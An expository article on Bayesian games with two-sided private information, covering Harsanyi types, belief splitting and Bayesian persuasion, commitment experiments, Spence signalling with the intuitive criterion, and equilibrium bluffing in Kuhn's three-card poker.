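# Revealing and hiding private information when both sides have secrets: belief manipulation in Bayesian games

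## What is a game in which both sides hold private information?

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The central prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In the simplest games, everyone knows all the payoffs, but people bargaining over a price, opponents in a lawsuit and hostile governments seldom do. A seller knows the lowest price she would take and the buyer knows the highest he would pay, but neither knows the other's figure. Such a game has two-sided private information, meaning each player knows something relevant that the other does not. A player's moves usually depend on her private information, so the other player can infer part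 of it by watching what she does.

John Harsanyi gave these games their standard form in three papers of 1967 and 1968. Around the same time, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, with Richard Stearns, wrote reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), these reports founded the theory of repeated games with private information. MIT Press published the reports in 1995.

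### Types and the chance move

When two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs, the first firm's price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs. It also depends on what the first firm thinks the second believes about the first firm's own costs, on what it thinks the second thinks about that belief, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the lack of progress in the theory of games with incomplete information.

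Harsanyi solved this by combining everything a player privately knows into a single item, her type, which covers both her own payoffs and how much she knows about the others. He then added an imaginary move at the start of the game, in which chance draws a type for every player from a probability distribution that all of them know. Each player sees only her own type. In the price example, chance determines each firm's costs and finances and how much each firm has found out about its rival. The players are then like card players who know the rules and the deck but haven't seen one another's hands. Game theorists already had methods for analyzing games of that kind, and they call a game in this form a Bayesian game.

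Chance draws the players' types from a distribution called the common prior. A player's prior is the probability she gives to the other's type before she observes anything he does. Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of course notes, calls a shared prior a strong assumption, because any difference between two players' beliefs must then come from a difference in what they have learned. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) point out in *Bayesian Games* that two players with a common prior cannot have common knowledge (each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on) that they assign different probabilities to the same event. Real people often seem to disagree in this way. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* separates games in which the players' beliefs could all come from one distribution from games in which they could not, and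 shows that where such a distribution exists it is essentially unique. Most later work keeps the common prior anyway, because without it almost any behaviour can be justified by some belief.

### Two claimants

Suppose that two people want the same prize. Chance makes each of them strong with probability 1/4 and weak with probability 3/4, and one draw has no bearing on the other. Each learns only her own strength. Then both choose, at the same moment, to claim or to yield. A player's payoff depends on her own type and on the two choices:

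| | Rival claims | Rival yields |
|---|---|---|
| Strong player claims | 1 | 2 |
| Weak player claims | −2 | 2 |
| Either type yields | 0 | 0 |

A strategy in a Bayesian game is a plan that names an action for every type a player might have been. Even a strong claimant needs a plan for being weak, because her rival does not know that she is strong. As Osborne and Rubinstein explain, he has to consider what she would have done if she were weak, and her own best choice depends on his reasoning. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one per player, in which each type of each player does as well as she can against the other's plan, averaged over the types the other may have. If the numbers of players, types and actions are finite, at least one such equilibrium exists, though the players may have to randomise.

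The strong are easy to deal with. Claiming brings them 1 or 2 and yielding brings 0, so they always claim.

Let c be the probability that the rival claims. A weak player who claims expects 2(1 − c) − 2c = 2 − 4c. If weak players never claimed, c would be 1/4, because only strong rivals would claim, and a weak player could earn 1 by claiming. If weak players always claimed, c would be 1 and each of them would lose 2. Neither is an equilibrium, so when both sides follow the same plan, weak players must be indifferent between claiming and not claiming, which requires c = 1/2. Strong rivals contribute 1/4 to c. Weak rivals, who make up 3/4 of possible rivals, must contribute the other 1/4, so they claim with probability 1/3. In this equilibrium, a weak player expects 0 and a strong player expects 1.5.

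What does a player learn on seeing her rival claim? Bayes' rule gives the answer. The posterior, meaning the probability she gives to his type after observing his action, is

P(strong | claim) = P(claim | strong) × P(strong) / P(claim) = (1 × 1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2.

Counting gives the same result. Of twelve typical rivals, three are strong, and all three claim. Three of the nine weak ones also claim, so half of the six claims come from strong players. A claim therefore raises the belief "strong" from 1/4 to 1/2, while a yield lowers it to 0, since only weak players yield. Posteriors always average to the prior when weighted by how often each occurs. Here claims and yields are equally frequent, so the average of 1/2 and 0 is the prior of 1/4.

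This behaviour is partly revealing: the types act with different probabilities, so the observer ends up better informed but still in doubt. Behaviour is separating when each type acts differently, so that the action reveals the type, and pooling when all types act alike and the observer learns nothing. Both occur in the claimants' game, which has two further, asymmetric equilibria. In one, the first player pools and the second separates. She is expected to claim whatever her type, so a weak second player yields, since he would certainly lose 2 by claiming, while a strong one claims and gets 1. Even a weak first player then does well to claim, because she meets resistance only a quarter of the time and her expected payoff is 1. The other equilibrium swaps the roles.

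Averaged over types, the first player expects 19/16 and the second 1/4, compared with 3/8 each in the symmetric equilibrium. The second player does poorly because the first is expected to claim, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't explain how that expectation arose. His choice reveals his type, but this doesn't hurt him, because the two choose simultaneously and she learns it too late to use it.

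### Whose secret, and how the secrets are related

Games in which only one side has private information are simpler. Osborne and Rubinstein analyse a dispute in which only the second player knows whether she is strong. A player who fights wins 1 if the other yields, and a player who yields gets 0. If both fight, the stronger wins 1 and the weaker loses 1. When the probability that the second player is strong is below one half, the first player fights, and the second fights if strong and yields if weak. When it is above one half, the first player yields and the second fights whether strong or weak. The second player's behaviour switches from separating to pooling as the prior crosses one half, and neither player randomises on either side of that point. When both sides have secrets, each player has to guess the other's type while the other guesses theirs. A weak claimant who bluffs may meet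 a strong rival or another bluffer, and two bluffers who meet each lose 2.

The other distinction is whether chance draws the players' types independently, so that a player learns nothing about the other's type from her own. The claimants' types have been independent so far, but Harsanyi's model does not require this, and he noted that in general chance must draw all the types together. Suppose the claimants' types tend to match. Both are strong with probability 1/8, both are weak with probability 5/8, and exactly one is strong with probability 1/4, with each equally likely to be the strong one. Each player is still strong with probability 1/4, but a strong player thinks her rival is strong with probability 1/2, and a weak player thinks so with probability only 1/6. Weak players are indifferent when 1/6 + (5/6)q = 1/2, where q is the probability that a weak rival claims, so q rises to 2/5.

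The same claim now moves a weak observer's belief from 1/6 to 1/3 and a strong observer's from 1/2 to 5/7. A player who makes a claim knows exactly what her rival will think of her afterwards if types are independent, but not if they are correlated, because his conclusion then depends on his own secret type. This is one reason theorists usually begin with independence. Aumann and Maschler's central analysis of contests with secrets on both sides, as Sorin describes it, assumes independent types.

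### When moves follow one another

Posterior beliefs affect play when the players still have a decision to make. If both players claim and then unexpectedly face the same choice again, each now believes the other is strong with probability 1/2. Strong players always claim, so the rival will claim with probability at least 1/2. A weak player therefore cannot gain by claiming, and in the symmetric equilibrium weak players now yield. A weak player who had foreseen the second round would have had an extra reason to claim in the first, because appearing strong makes weak rivals yield later.

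Games of this sort call for perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is stricter than Bayesian Nash equilibrium. It specifies the players' strategies and their beliefs at every point where someone has to choose. Each player's strategy must be a best reply from each of those points on, given those beliefs, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

Bayes' rule does not apply when the observer sees an action that no type ever takes, because the rule would divide by the probability of that action, which is zero. Rasmusen (2005) shows how much this can matter with an example in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*. A firm that already holds a market earns 50 if it shares the market with a newcomer. If it fights, it earns 0 against a strong newcomer and 60 against a weak one, and the two types are equally likely. In one equilibrium, both types enter and the firm shares, because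 fighting would bring 30 on average. In another, both types stay out because they expect the firm to fight. The firm would fight because it would believe that any newcomer that entered was weak with probability 0.9, so fighting would bring 54 on average. Nobody ever enters, so nothing contradicts this belief. Rasmusen calls the second equilibrium implausible, and it is hard to see why weak newcomers would enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones, but the definition of equilibrium allows it.

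Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, also required every decision to be part of an optimal plan for the rest of the game, with beliefs specified even at points that equilibrium play never reaches. They added that these beliefs must be the limit of those Bayes' rule would give if every action had a small chance of happening by mistake, as that chance shrinks to zero. This condition does not rule out Rasmusen's second equilibrium, since one can suppose that weak newcomers make the mistake more often. It does rule out the kind of belief that Watson (2025) describes in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, where a player chooses a test of some fact he has not seen. Under a loose reading of "Bayes' rule where it applies", an onlooker could conclude from a surprising choice of test that the fact is unfavourable, even though the player who chose the test does not know the fact.

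Watson complains that applied work often leaves such conditions on beliefs unstated. For independent types, the standard conditions come from Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. Beliefs about a player's type change only in response to that player's own actions, beliefs about different players stay independent, and after an event that had been given zero probability, players go back to updating by Bayes' rule where possible. When both sides have secrets, my move may therefore change your beliefs about my type but not anyone's beliefs about yours.

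### The value of a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose Ann and Bob each pick Left or Right, and Bob pays Ann 2 if both pick Left, 1 if both pick Right, and nothing otherwise. If Ann picks Left with probability 1/3, she expects 2/3 whatever Bob does. If Bob picks Left with probability 1/3, he pays 2/3 on average whatever Ann does. Ann can secure an average of 2/3 and Bob can hold her to it, so 2/3 is the value of the game. By the minmax theorem, the most one player can secure on average equals the least the other can hold them to in every finite zero-sum game. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) applies the theorem to games with any fixed number of rounds by taking the average payoff per round.

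Private information requires no new definition, because expected payments replace certain ones. Let the payment for Left and Left be either 4 or 0, with equal probability, and leave the rest as before. If neither player knows which it is, the expected payment is still 2 and the value is still 2/3. If only Ann knows, the value of a single play rises to 4/5. She always picks Right when the payment is 0, and picks Left only two times in five when it is 4, because Bob would always pick Right if she picked Left more often. Her knowledge is worth 2/15 to her in a single play. If they played again with the same payments, Bob could infer from a first move of Left that the payment is 4.

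## How can an informed player shape what others believe?

If Ann and Bob play their game twice, Ann's first move helps determine the payment in the first round and changes what Bob believes in the second. She controls how much he learns by choosing how much her move depends on the payment that only she knows. But she cannot make him believe whatever she likes, because a Bayesian opponent who understands her strategy takes into account her reasons for using it. She can only choose which beliefs he may end up with and how often he reaches each one.

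### Splitting a belief

A signal is anything the other player can observe, such as a move, a statement, a test result or a silence. Suppose the informed player is of type k with prior probability p(k), and type k sends signal s with probability x(s|k). Signal s then occurs with probability λ(s), the sum of p(k)x(s|k) over all types, and by Bayes' rule the posterior probability of type k is q(k|s) = p(k)x(s|k)/λ(s). When each posterior is multiplied by the probability of its signal, λ(s) cancels, and adding over the signals gives p(k) times the sum of x(s|k) over s. That sum is 1 because type k always sends some signal, so the total is p(k). Posteriors therefore average to the prior under every strategy, as they did for the two claimants.

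Aumann and Maschler's splitting lemma is the converse. If the prior is a weighted average of some beliefs q(·|s), with positive weights λ(s) that sum to 1, then the informed player can lead her opponent to exactly those beliefs with exactly those probabilities. The proof, as Renault gives it, consists of writing down the rule:

x(s|k) = λ(s) q(k|s) / p(k).

For each type k, the numbers x(s|k) sum to 1 over the signals, because the products λ(s)q(k|s) sum to p(k) by assumption. Since p(k)x(s|k) = λ(s)q(k|s) and the beliefs q(k|s) sum to 1 over the types, signal s occurs with probability λ(s). Bayes' rule then gives the posterior λ(s)q(k|s)/λ(s) = q(k|s). Types with zero prior probability never occur, so it doesn't matter which signals they send.

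Suppose types A and B are equally likely, and the informed player wants her opponent to end up believing she is type A with probability either 3/4 or 1/4. These two beliefs must average to the prior of 1/2, so each must occur half the time. By the formula, type A sends the signal "high" with probability (1/2 × 3/4)/(1/2) = 3/4, and type B sends it with probability 1/4. Among eight players, four of each type, three A's and one B send "high" on average, so a player who sends it is an A with probability 3/4.

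Under this split, the opponent's average belief in A is 1/2 only if we average over both types. It is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8 when the player is type A, and 3/8 when the player is type B. On average, then, the opponent's belief moves towards the truth, and no rule can make it move away. A type B player who wants to pass for type A can do no better, on average, than to reveal nothing and leave the belief at 1/2. The prior also limits how often a belief can be high. Since beliefs cannot fall below 0, a belief of q or more can occur with probability at most p/q, where p is the prior.

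The same holds round by round in a longer game. The opponent's current belief is the average of his possible beliefs in the next round, weighted by their probabilities. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale, and Renault points out that the informed player can produce essentially any martingale that starts from the prior. She can reveal information gradually or all at once, but she cannot make beliefs drift in a direction the opponent could predict.

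### When it pays to spread beliefs

Let f(p) be what the informed player can get when her opponent holds belief p and learns nothing more. If she splits p into several posteriors, she gets the average of f at those posteriors, weighted by the probability of each, so her best split depends on the shape of f.

In one of Renault's examples, a zero-sum game, the graph of f looks like the letter M. It is 0 at beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1, and straight lines connect these points to peaks of height 1 at beliefs 1/4 and 3/4. A string pulled tight over the top of the M would follow the outer slopes up to the peaks and run flat between them. The string traces the concavification of f, written cav f, which is the smallest concave function lying on or above f. A concave function is one whose graph never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. At belief 1/2 the informed player gets 0 if she reveals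 nothing, but she can get 1, the height of the string, by splitting the belief into 3/4 and 1/4. At belief 1/8 the string lies on the graph, so she gains nothing by revealing information. Aumann and Maschler introduced this construction for long repeated games, where it gives the value of the game.

### A prosecutor and a judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, applied the same geometry to a single decision. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant whether or not he is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts when she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. Neither knows the truth, but the prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert.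 The law requires him to report the full result.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better by splitting the prior 0.3 into the beliefs 0 and 0.5, which must have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 because 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By the splitting formula, every guilty defendant gets an incriminating report, and an innocent defendant gets one with probability (0.6 × 0.5)/0.7 = 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones get incriminating reports. The judge convicts all 60, knowing that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

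The prosecutor's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when the judge's belief in guilt reaches 0.5. The string runs straight from 0 at belief 0 up to 1 at belief 0.5, so its height at the prior belief of 0.3 is 0.6. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, since she is right about 70 defendants in 100, the same as if she acquitted all of them. The prosecutor's best investigation leaves her exactly undecided when she convicts, because if she were any surer, the prosecutor could incriminate a few more innocent people and still win. It leaves her certain of innocence when she acquits, because clearing a guilty defendant would lose the prosecutor a conviction.

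The prosecutor's report is random for innocent defendants, and it is natural to ask when a sender would rather reveal everything or nothing. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, answered this for a receiver who simply tries to name the true state. With two states of unequal probability, it depends on what the sender gains when the receiver gets the state wrong:

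- If he gains from neither mistake, he reveals the state.
- If he gains from a mistake when the less likely state is true, and at least as much as from the opposite mistake, he reveals nothing. The receiver already guesses the likelier state, so silence produces the mistake he wants.
- If he gains from a mistake when the likelier state is true, and more than from the opposite one, he randomises.

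The prosecutor gains when the judge convicts the innocent, who are the majority, and loses when she acquits the guilty, so he randomises. With three or more states, a sender may also do best by sending the same message in several states without randomising, which Kazıklı and colleagues call quantising. A school does this when it gives good and excellent students the same grade.

Kazıklı and colleagues also prove that the sender reveals everything if he and the receiver want the same thing, and nothing if their interests are exactly opposed. The M-shaped example is consistent with this even though it is zero-sum, because its informed player has moves of her own and can use what she knows in choosing them. They also show that if the receiver tries to name the state and the sender's payoff never jumps as her belief changes, revealing either everything or nothing is always best. Similarly, Kamenica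 and Gentzkow's lobbyist, who commissions a study for a politician, funds a fully revealing study if his preferred policy follows the facts closely enough, and otherwise funds none.

Kazıklı and colleagues call randomised signals misinformation, which seems the wrong word for this model. After an incriminating report, the judge believes the defendant is guilty with probability 1/2, and half of the defendants with such reports are guilty.

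### Why the prosecutor needs commitment

Commitment is the ability to fix a rule for revealing information in advance, with no chance to depart from it later. Without it, the prosecutor's plan fails, because he would rather report "guilty" even when he learns that a defendant is innocent. The judge expects this, so she learns nothing from the report, keeps her belief at 0.3 and acquits everyone. Such reports are cheap talk, meaning messages that do not directly affect payoffs, are not binding and cannot be checked.

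Now suppose the prosecutor knows the truth and can withhold evidence but not fake it. He shows proof of guilt whenever he has it, so the judge takes silence to mean innocence. The prosecutor wins 30% of cases this way, compared with 60% with commitment and none with cheap talk. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication can give him more than commitment does.

They also show that he need not commit to disclosing the result of an imperfect investigation, as long as he chooses the investigation publicly and sees only its result. He can still win 60% of the time, because the judge treats a missing result as a bad one. The judge must know which investigation he chose, and he must be unable to fake the outcome. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals similarly require researchers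 to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone.

Partial commitment can also be enough. Suppose the prosecutor follows his announced rule with probability ρ and otherwise reports "guilty" whatever he has found. An innocent defendant then gets an incriminating report with probability at least 1 − ρ. The judge convicts only if this probability is no more than 3/7, so if ρ is below 4/7 the prosecutor wins no convictions. Above 4/7, he can still win convictions in 60% of cases by announcing a more honest rule to make up for the lies the judge expects. With ρ = 0.8, he announces that he will incriminate innocent defendants with probability 2/7, so they get an incriminating report with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/7 = 3/7. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* treats a similar problem, in which a political leader sometimes dictates what a central bank reports.

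### Commitment in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested this in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2019; final version in *Econometrica*, 2022) with 384 New York University undergraduates in 24 sessions. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. The sender first announced, for each colour, how often she would send "red", "blue" or no message. She then saw the ball and could secretly revise her plan. The receiver's message came from the announced plan with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session. In half of the sessions the sender could send any message, and in the rest she could only tell the truth or stay silent. Each subject played 25 rounds in one role with random partners.

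With full commitment and free messages, the best plan is to send "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. A "red" message then raises the receiver's belief that the ball is red from 1/3 to 1/2. A sender who cannot lie can achieve the same result by staying silent whenever this plan calls for "red". Fréchette and colleagues measured the information in the messages by the correlation, over the last ten rounds, between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian receiver would make. A correlation of 0 means the guess would be unrelated to the colour, and 1 means it would always be right.

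| Probability that the announced plan applies | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free messages, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Free messages, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Truth or silence, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Truth or silence, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment made free messages more informative and verifiable messages less informative. The subjects also understood why commitment mattered. When messages were free and the announced plan applied 80% of the time, senders' announced plans had a correlation of 0.43, but their secret revisions had a correlation of only 0.02. Receivers largely ignored announced plans that applied 20% of the time and responded strongly to those that always applied.

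The sizes of the effects were further from the theory, most of all with verifiable messages, where full commitment lowered the correlation by 0.13 instead of 0.50. Fréchette and colleagues reject dislike of lying as the explanation because it cannot explain why senders reveal too little when messages are unverifiable and too much when they are verifiable. They instead propose "commitment blindness", in which some senders act as if they had no commitment, so they always say "red" when they can lie and always prove a red ball when they can't. In treatments with partial commitment, where the same sender made both choices, they found a group who behaved this way.

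Fréchette and colleagues also ran a version in which receivers needed a belief of 0.75 before red was the better guess. Senders should then reveal much more, and the predicted correlation rises to 0.79. In preliminary results presented in 2017, the correlation was 0.45 in this version and 0.34 in the standard one, a difference too small to be statistically clear.

### A judge with private information

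The judge may have a secret of her own. Suppose she is either lenient and convicts at a belief of 0.5, or strict and convicts only at 0.75, and the prosecutor thinks the two equally likely. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method still works, but the prosecutor's payoff at each belief is now the probability that the judge convicts. If he aims at 0.5, he reaches that belief 60% of the time and wins only against a lenient judge, so he wins 30% of the time overall. If he aims at 0.75, he reaches it 0.3/0.75 = 40% of the time and then wins against either type. He therefore runs the more informative investigation, and the lenient judge benefits from his uncertainty about her type. If the probability that she is strict is below 1/3, he aims at 0.5 instead.

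If he asked the judge which type she is and tailored the investigation to her answer, a lenient judge would say she was strict, because she learns more from the investigation designed for strict judges. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, proved that a menu of investigations never beats a single public one when the receiver has two actions, her payoff is linear in the state and her type is independent of it. The proof uses the receiver's expected payoff as a function of her type. Under any menu, this function is convex and lies between her payoffs with no information and with full information. Any such function can also come from a single public investigation, and the function determines the sender's payoff. With more than two actions, tailoring can achieve strictly more, as Kolotilin and colleagues show in their supplement.

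Kolotilin and colleagues also found the best public rule when the state can take a range of values. If the receiver's types follow a log-concave distribution, a class that includes the bell curve and the uniform distribution, the sender should reveal every state below some threshold and lump together all those above it. When they apply this to media control, the government in their model allows sufficiently loyal outlets to broadcast and bans the rest.

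The original 60% scheme leaves the judge exactly undecided after an incriminating report, so even slight private knowledge can change her verdict. The prosecutor can adjust for this with little loss. Suppose she has a private hint about guilt that is right 51% of the time. If he doesn't adjust, she convicts only when both the report and the hint point to guilt, and he wins 30% of cases. If he designs the report to raise her belief in guilt to 0.51, she convicts after an incriminating report even when her hint points to innocence, and he wins 0.3/0.51, or about 59%. Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, show more generally that when the sender can commit, his loss approaches zero as the receiver's information becomes negligible, whereas some cheap-talk equilibria break down however little she knows.

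An error about the prior is more dangerous. If only 25% of defendants are guilty and the judge knows this but the prosecutor assumes 30%, the judge's belief in guilt after an incriminating report is 0.44, so she acquits everyone. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, studies the case where the judge knows the prior but the prosecutor does not. Rosenthal shows that with two states the problem has a saddle point, meaning a signal and a worst-case prior that are each the best choice against the other.

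### A prosecutor who already knows

So far the prosecutor has chosen his investigation before learning the truth. Koessler and Skreta (2023), in *Informed Information Design*, study a sender who already knows the state when he picks a disclosure rule. He still cannot falsify the result, but his choice of rule may now reveal what he knows. When the judge can only convict or acquit, the prosecutor's prior knowledge makes no difference. If he knows that the defendant is guilty, the 60% scheme already guarantees a conviction, so he can't do better.

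In Koessler and Skreta's example with three verdicts, it matters whether the prosecutor chooses his scheme before or after he learns the truth. The judge acquits if she puts the probability of guilt below 1/3, gives two decades in prison from 1/3, and three from 2/3. The prosecutor's payoff is the number of decades, and I take a prior of 1/6. Before he knows the truth, he does best to split the prior into beliefs of 0 and 1/3, which gives him 1 decade on average, against 0.75 if he splits it into 0 and 2/3. But under the first scheme, a prosecutor who knows that the defendant is guilty gets only two decades, and he could get three by revealing everything. If he doesn't, the judge has reason to suspect that the defendant is innocent.

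Perfect Bayesian equilibrium doesn't rule out the milder scheme, or even an outcome in which the prosecutor reveals nothing. The definition lets the judge hold almost any belief after an unexpected choice, as in Rasmusen's example of market entry, so the judge may respond to any other investigation by presuming innocence and ignoring the evidence. Koessler and Skreta therefore look for rules that no type of sender would want to abandon if the receiver attributes a departure only to types that would gain from it. They prove that such rules always exist. In a large class of problems where receivers have two actions, the rule that is best for the sender before learning the state is one of them.

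### When the opponent misreads the strategy

All these results assume that the opponent knows the strategy behind the signals. Renault notes that the opponent cannot work out the posteriors otherwise, and Kamenica (2019) includes in the definition of Bayesian persuasion that decision makers understand how the information arises. If the opponent is wrong about the strategy, his posteriors still average to the prior under the probabilities he assumes, but not necessarily under the actual ones. An informed player can then shift the opponent's beliefs on average.

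Suppose the judge thinks the prosecutor is running the 60% investigation, but he reports "guilty" every time. She believes each defendant is guilty with probability 0.5, although the true rate is 0.3, and she convicts everyone. She is right about 30 defendants in 100 instead of 70. Too much suspicion hurts the prosecutor. If he runs the 60% investigation honestly, but the judge thinks that half of all innocent defendants get an incriminating report, her belief in guilt after such a report is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46, and she acquits everyone.

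A judge who understands the strategy can always ignore the report, so on average it cannot leave her worse off. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest using this as a test of rationality, since if persuasion systematically harms its targets, they are probably not fully rational. The receivers studied by Fréchette and colleagues saw through announcements that the sender could easily abandon, but Fréchette and colleagues also cite earlier cheap-talk experiments, including one by Cai and Wang in 2006, in which receivers trusted senders too much.

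## How do signalling equilibria arise when both sides have something to signal?

Without commitment, the prosecutor would report "guilty" whatever he found, so the judge would ignore him. A sender who has made no commitment can still convey information if her signal is costly, and more costly for the types she doesn't want to be mistaken for.

### Education as a signal

Michael Spence brought this idea into economics in 1973 with a model of hiring. A worker knows her own ability. An employer does not, but he can see how long she studied. Suppose an able worker produces 100 and a less able one 60, however long they study. Competition among employers pushes each worker's wage up to her expected output. A year of study costs an able worker 10 and a less able one 20, because she finds it harder.

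Suppose employers pay 100 to anyone with at least e years of study and 60 to everyone else. A less able worker who studies for e years is left with 100 − 20e, which is no more than 60 if e is 2 or more, so she has no reason to study. An able worker is left with 100 − 10e, which is at least 60 if e is 4 or less. Every e between 2 and 4 therefore gives a separating equilibrium. In the one with the least study, able workers study for two years and keep 80, which is 20 less than they would earn if employers could see their ability.

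Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, builds the cheapest separating equilibrium for any finite number of types. The lowest type does what it would do if everyone knew its type. Each higher type in turn picks the signal it likes best among those that the type just below would not want to copy. The construction relies on the single-crossing condition: if a lower type is willing to send a higher signal in return for a better response, every higher type strictly prefers to do so. In symbols, for signals s′ > s and types t′ > t,

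U(t, s, a) ≤ U(t, s′, a′) implies U(t′, s, a) < U(t′, s′, a′),

where a and a′ are the receiver's responses. The name comes from a graph of wages against education, on which the indifference curves of two types cross at most once. Here a less able worker needs 20 more in wages to accept another year of study, and an able worker needs only 10. Under this condition, higher types never send lower signals than lower types in any equilibrium. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, warn that the condition is not natural everywhere, and give models of litigation as an exception.

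There are also pooling equilibria. If three workers in four are able, average output is 90. Nobody studies and everyone earns 90, provided employers would assume that anyone who studied was less able. All workers could also pool on any amount of education up to a year and a half, if employers would assume the same of anyone who chose a different amount. Kreps and Sobel say that in such equilibria the receiver "threatens with beliefs".

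### Discarding equilibria that rest on odd beliefs

In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion, a test for such beliefs. It applies to signals that nobody sends in a given equilibrium. On seeing such a signal, the receiver rules out every type that would do worse by sending it than in the equilibrium, even with the most favourable response. The equilibrium fails if some remaining type would then be sure to gain from sending the signal.

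Suppose that in equilibrium nobody studies, and then one worker studies for nine months. A less able worker would end up with at most 100 − 15 = 85, less than the 90 she already has, while an able worker could get 92.5. Employers should therefore conclude that the student is able, and the equilibrium fails. As Noldeke and van Damme (1990) recount in *Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market*, Spence found many equilibria, and Cho and Kreps showed that only the best separating one passes this test. With more than two types, theorists often need a stricter test such as condition D1, under which the receiver attributes an unexpected signal to the types with the most to gain from it.

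Here the criterion discards an outcome in which everyone earns 90 and keeps one that is worse for everyone, leaving able workers with 80 and the others with 60. The reasoning behind the criterion is also open to doubt, because it assumes that a less able worker can count on her 90. If all the able workers studied for nine months, employers would pay only 60 to anyone who hadn't, and the less able would rather study too and get 85. Kreps and Sobel report the general objection that if an equilibrium is suspect, its payoffs are not a safe benchmark for judging departures from it.

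An example from Rasmusen supports the criterion better. One potential applicant in ten loves economics, and the rest hate it. The student and the university each gain 20 if the university admits a lover to its PhD programme, and each lose 10 if it admits a hater. A rejected applicant loses 1. In one equilibrium nobody applies, because the university would assume that an applicant was an average member of the population and reject him. But a hater loses by applying whether or not he gets in, so any applicant must be a lover, and the criterion rules this equilibrium out. In Rasmusen's market-entry game, by contrast, both types of newcomer would gain by entering if the firm shared the market. The criterion therefore excludes neither type, and the implausible equilibrium survives.

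### Bluffing in three-card poker

When the receiver also has a secret, what he learns from a signal depends on what he already knows. Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* solves a game that shows this with three cards, usually called the Jack, Queen and King. Ann and Bob each put 1 into the pot and draw a card. Ann moves first and either bets 1 or passes. If she bets, Bob either calls by matching her bet or folds and loses his 1. If she passes, Bob either passes, and the higher card wins the pot, or bets, and Ann then calls or folds.

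A player with the Jack never calls, since the Jack cannot win, and a player with the King never folds. Bob always bets a King after Ann passes. Neither player gains by opening the betting with a Queen, because an opponent with the Jack would fold and an opponent with the King would call. Separating play, in which players bet only with the King, cannot be an equilibrium, because a player with the Queen would then fold to every bet, and players with the Jack would start betting.

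Let Ann bet a Jack with probability a. The other probabilities follow from four points at which a player must be indifferent.

- Bob holds the Queen and Ann bets. Folding costs him 1, and calling wins or loses 2. If Ann has the King with probability p, he is indifferent when 2(1 − p) − 2p = −1, so p = 3/4. Before the bet he thought the Jack and King equally likely, so Ann must bet Kings three times as often as Jacks, with probability 3a. Since 3a cannot exceed 1, a is at most 1/3.
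- Ann holds the Jack. Passing always costs her 1. If she bets, she loses 2 to a King. Against a Queen she loses 2 if Bob calls and wins 1 if he folds. She is indifferent when Bob calls with a Queen one time in three.
- Ann holds the Queen, has passed, and Bob bets. Her odds are the same as Bob's were, so she too must put 3/4 on the King. Bob bets every King, so he must bet one Jack in three.
- Bob holds the Jack and Ann has passed. Passing costs him 1. Betting wins 1 if she folds a Queen and otherwise loses 2. Ann always passes a Queen and passes a King with probability 1 − 3a, which makes him indifferent when she calls with a Queen with probability a + 1/3.

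Ann is also indifferent between betting and checking a King, since either earns her 7/6 on average. So she has an equilibrium strategy for each a from 0 to 1/3, while Bob has only one. If he called with Queens more than one time in three, Ann would never bluff with a Jack and would always bet a King, and he would then do better to fold. If he called less often, she would always bluff, and he would do better to call.

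The value is easiest to find when a = 0 and Ann always passes first. The six deals are equally likely.

| Ann's card | Bob's card | Ann's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | 2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | 4/3 |
| King | Queen | 1 |

In the third row, Bob passes two times in three and Ann wins 1. When he bluffs, she calls one time in three and wins 2, and otherwise folds and loses 1, so she averages 0. The six results add up to −1/3, so Ann loses 1/18 per hand. She loses the same amount at every other a, because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value. Kuhn thought it plausible that Ann's disadvantage came from having to take the initiative.

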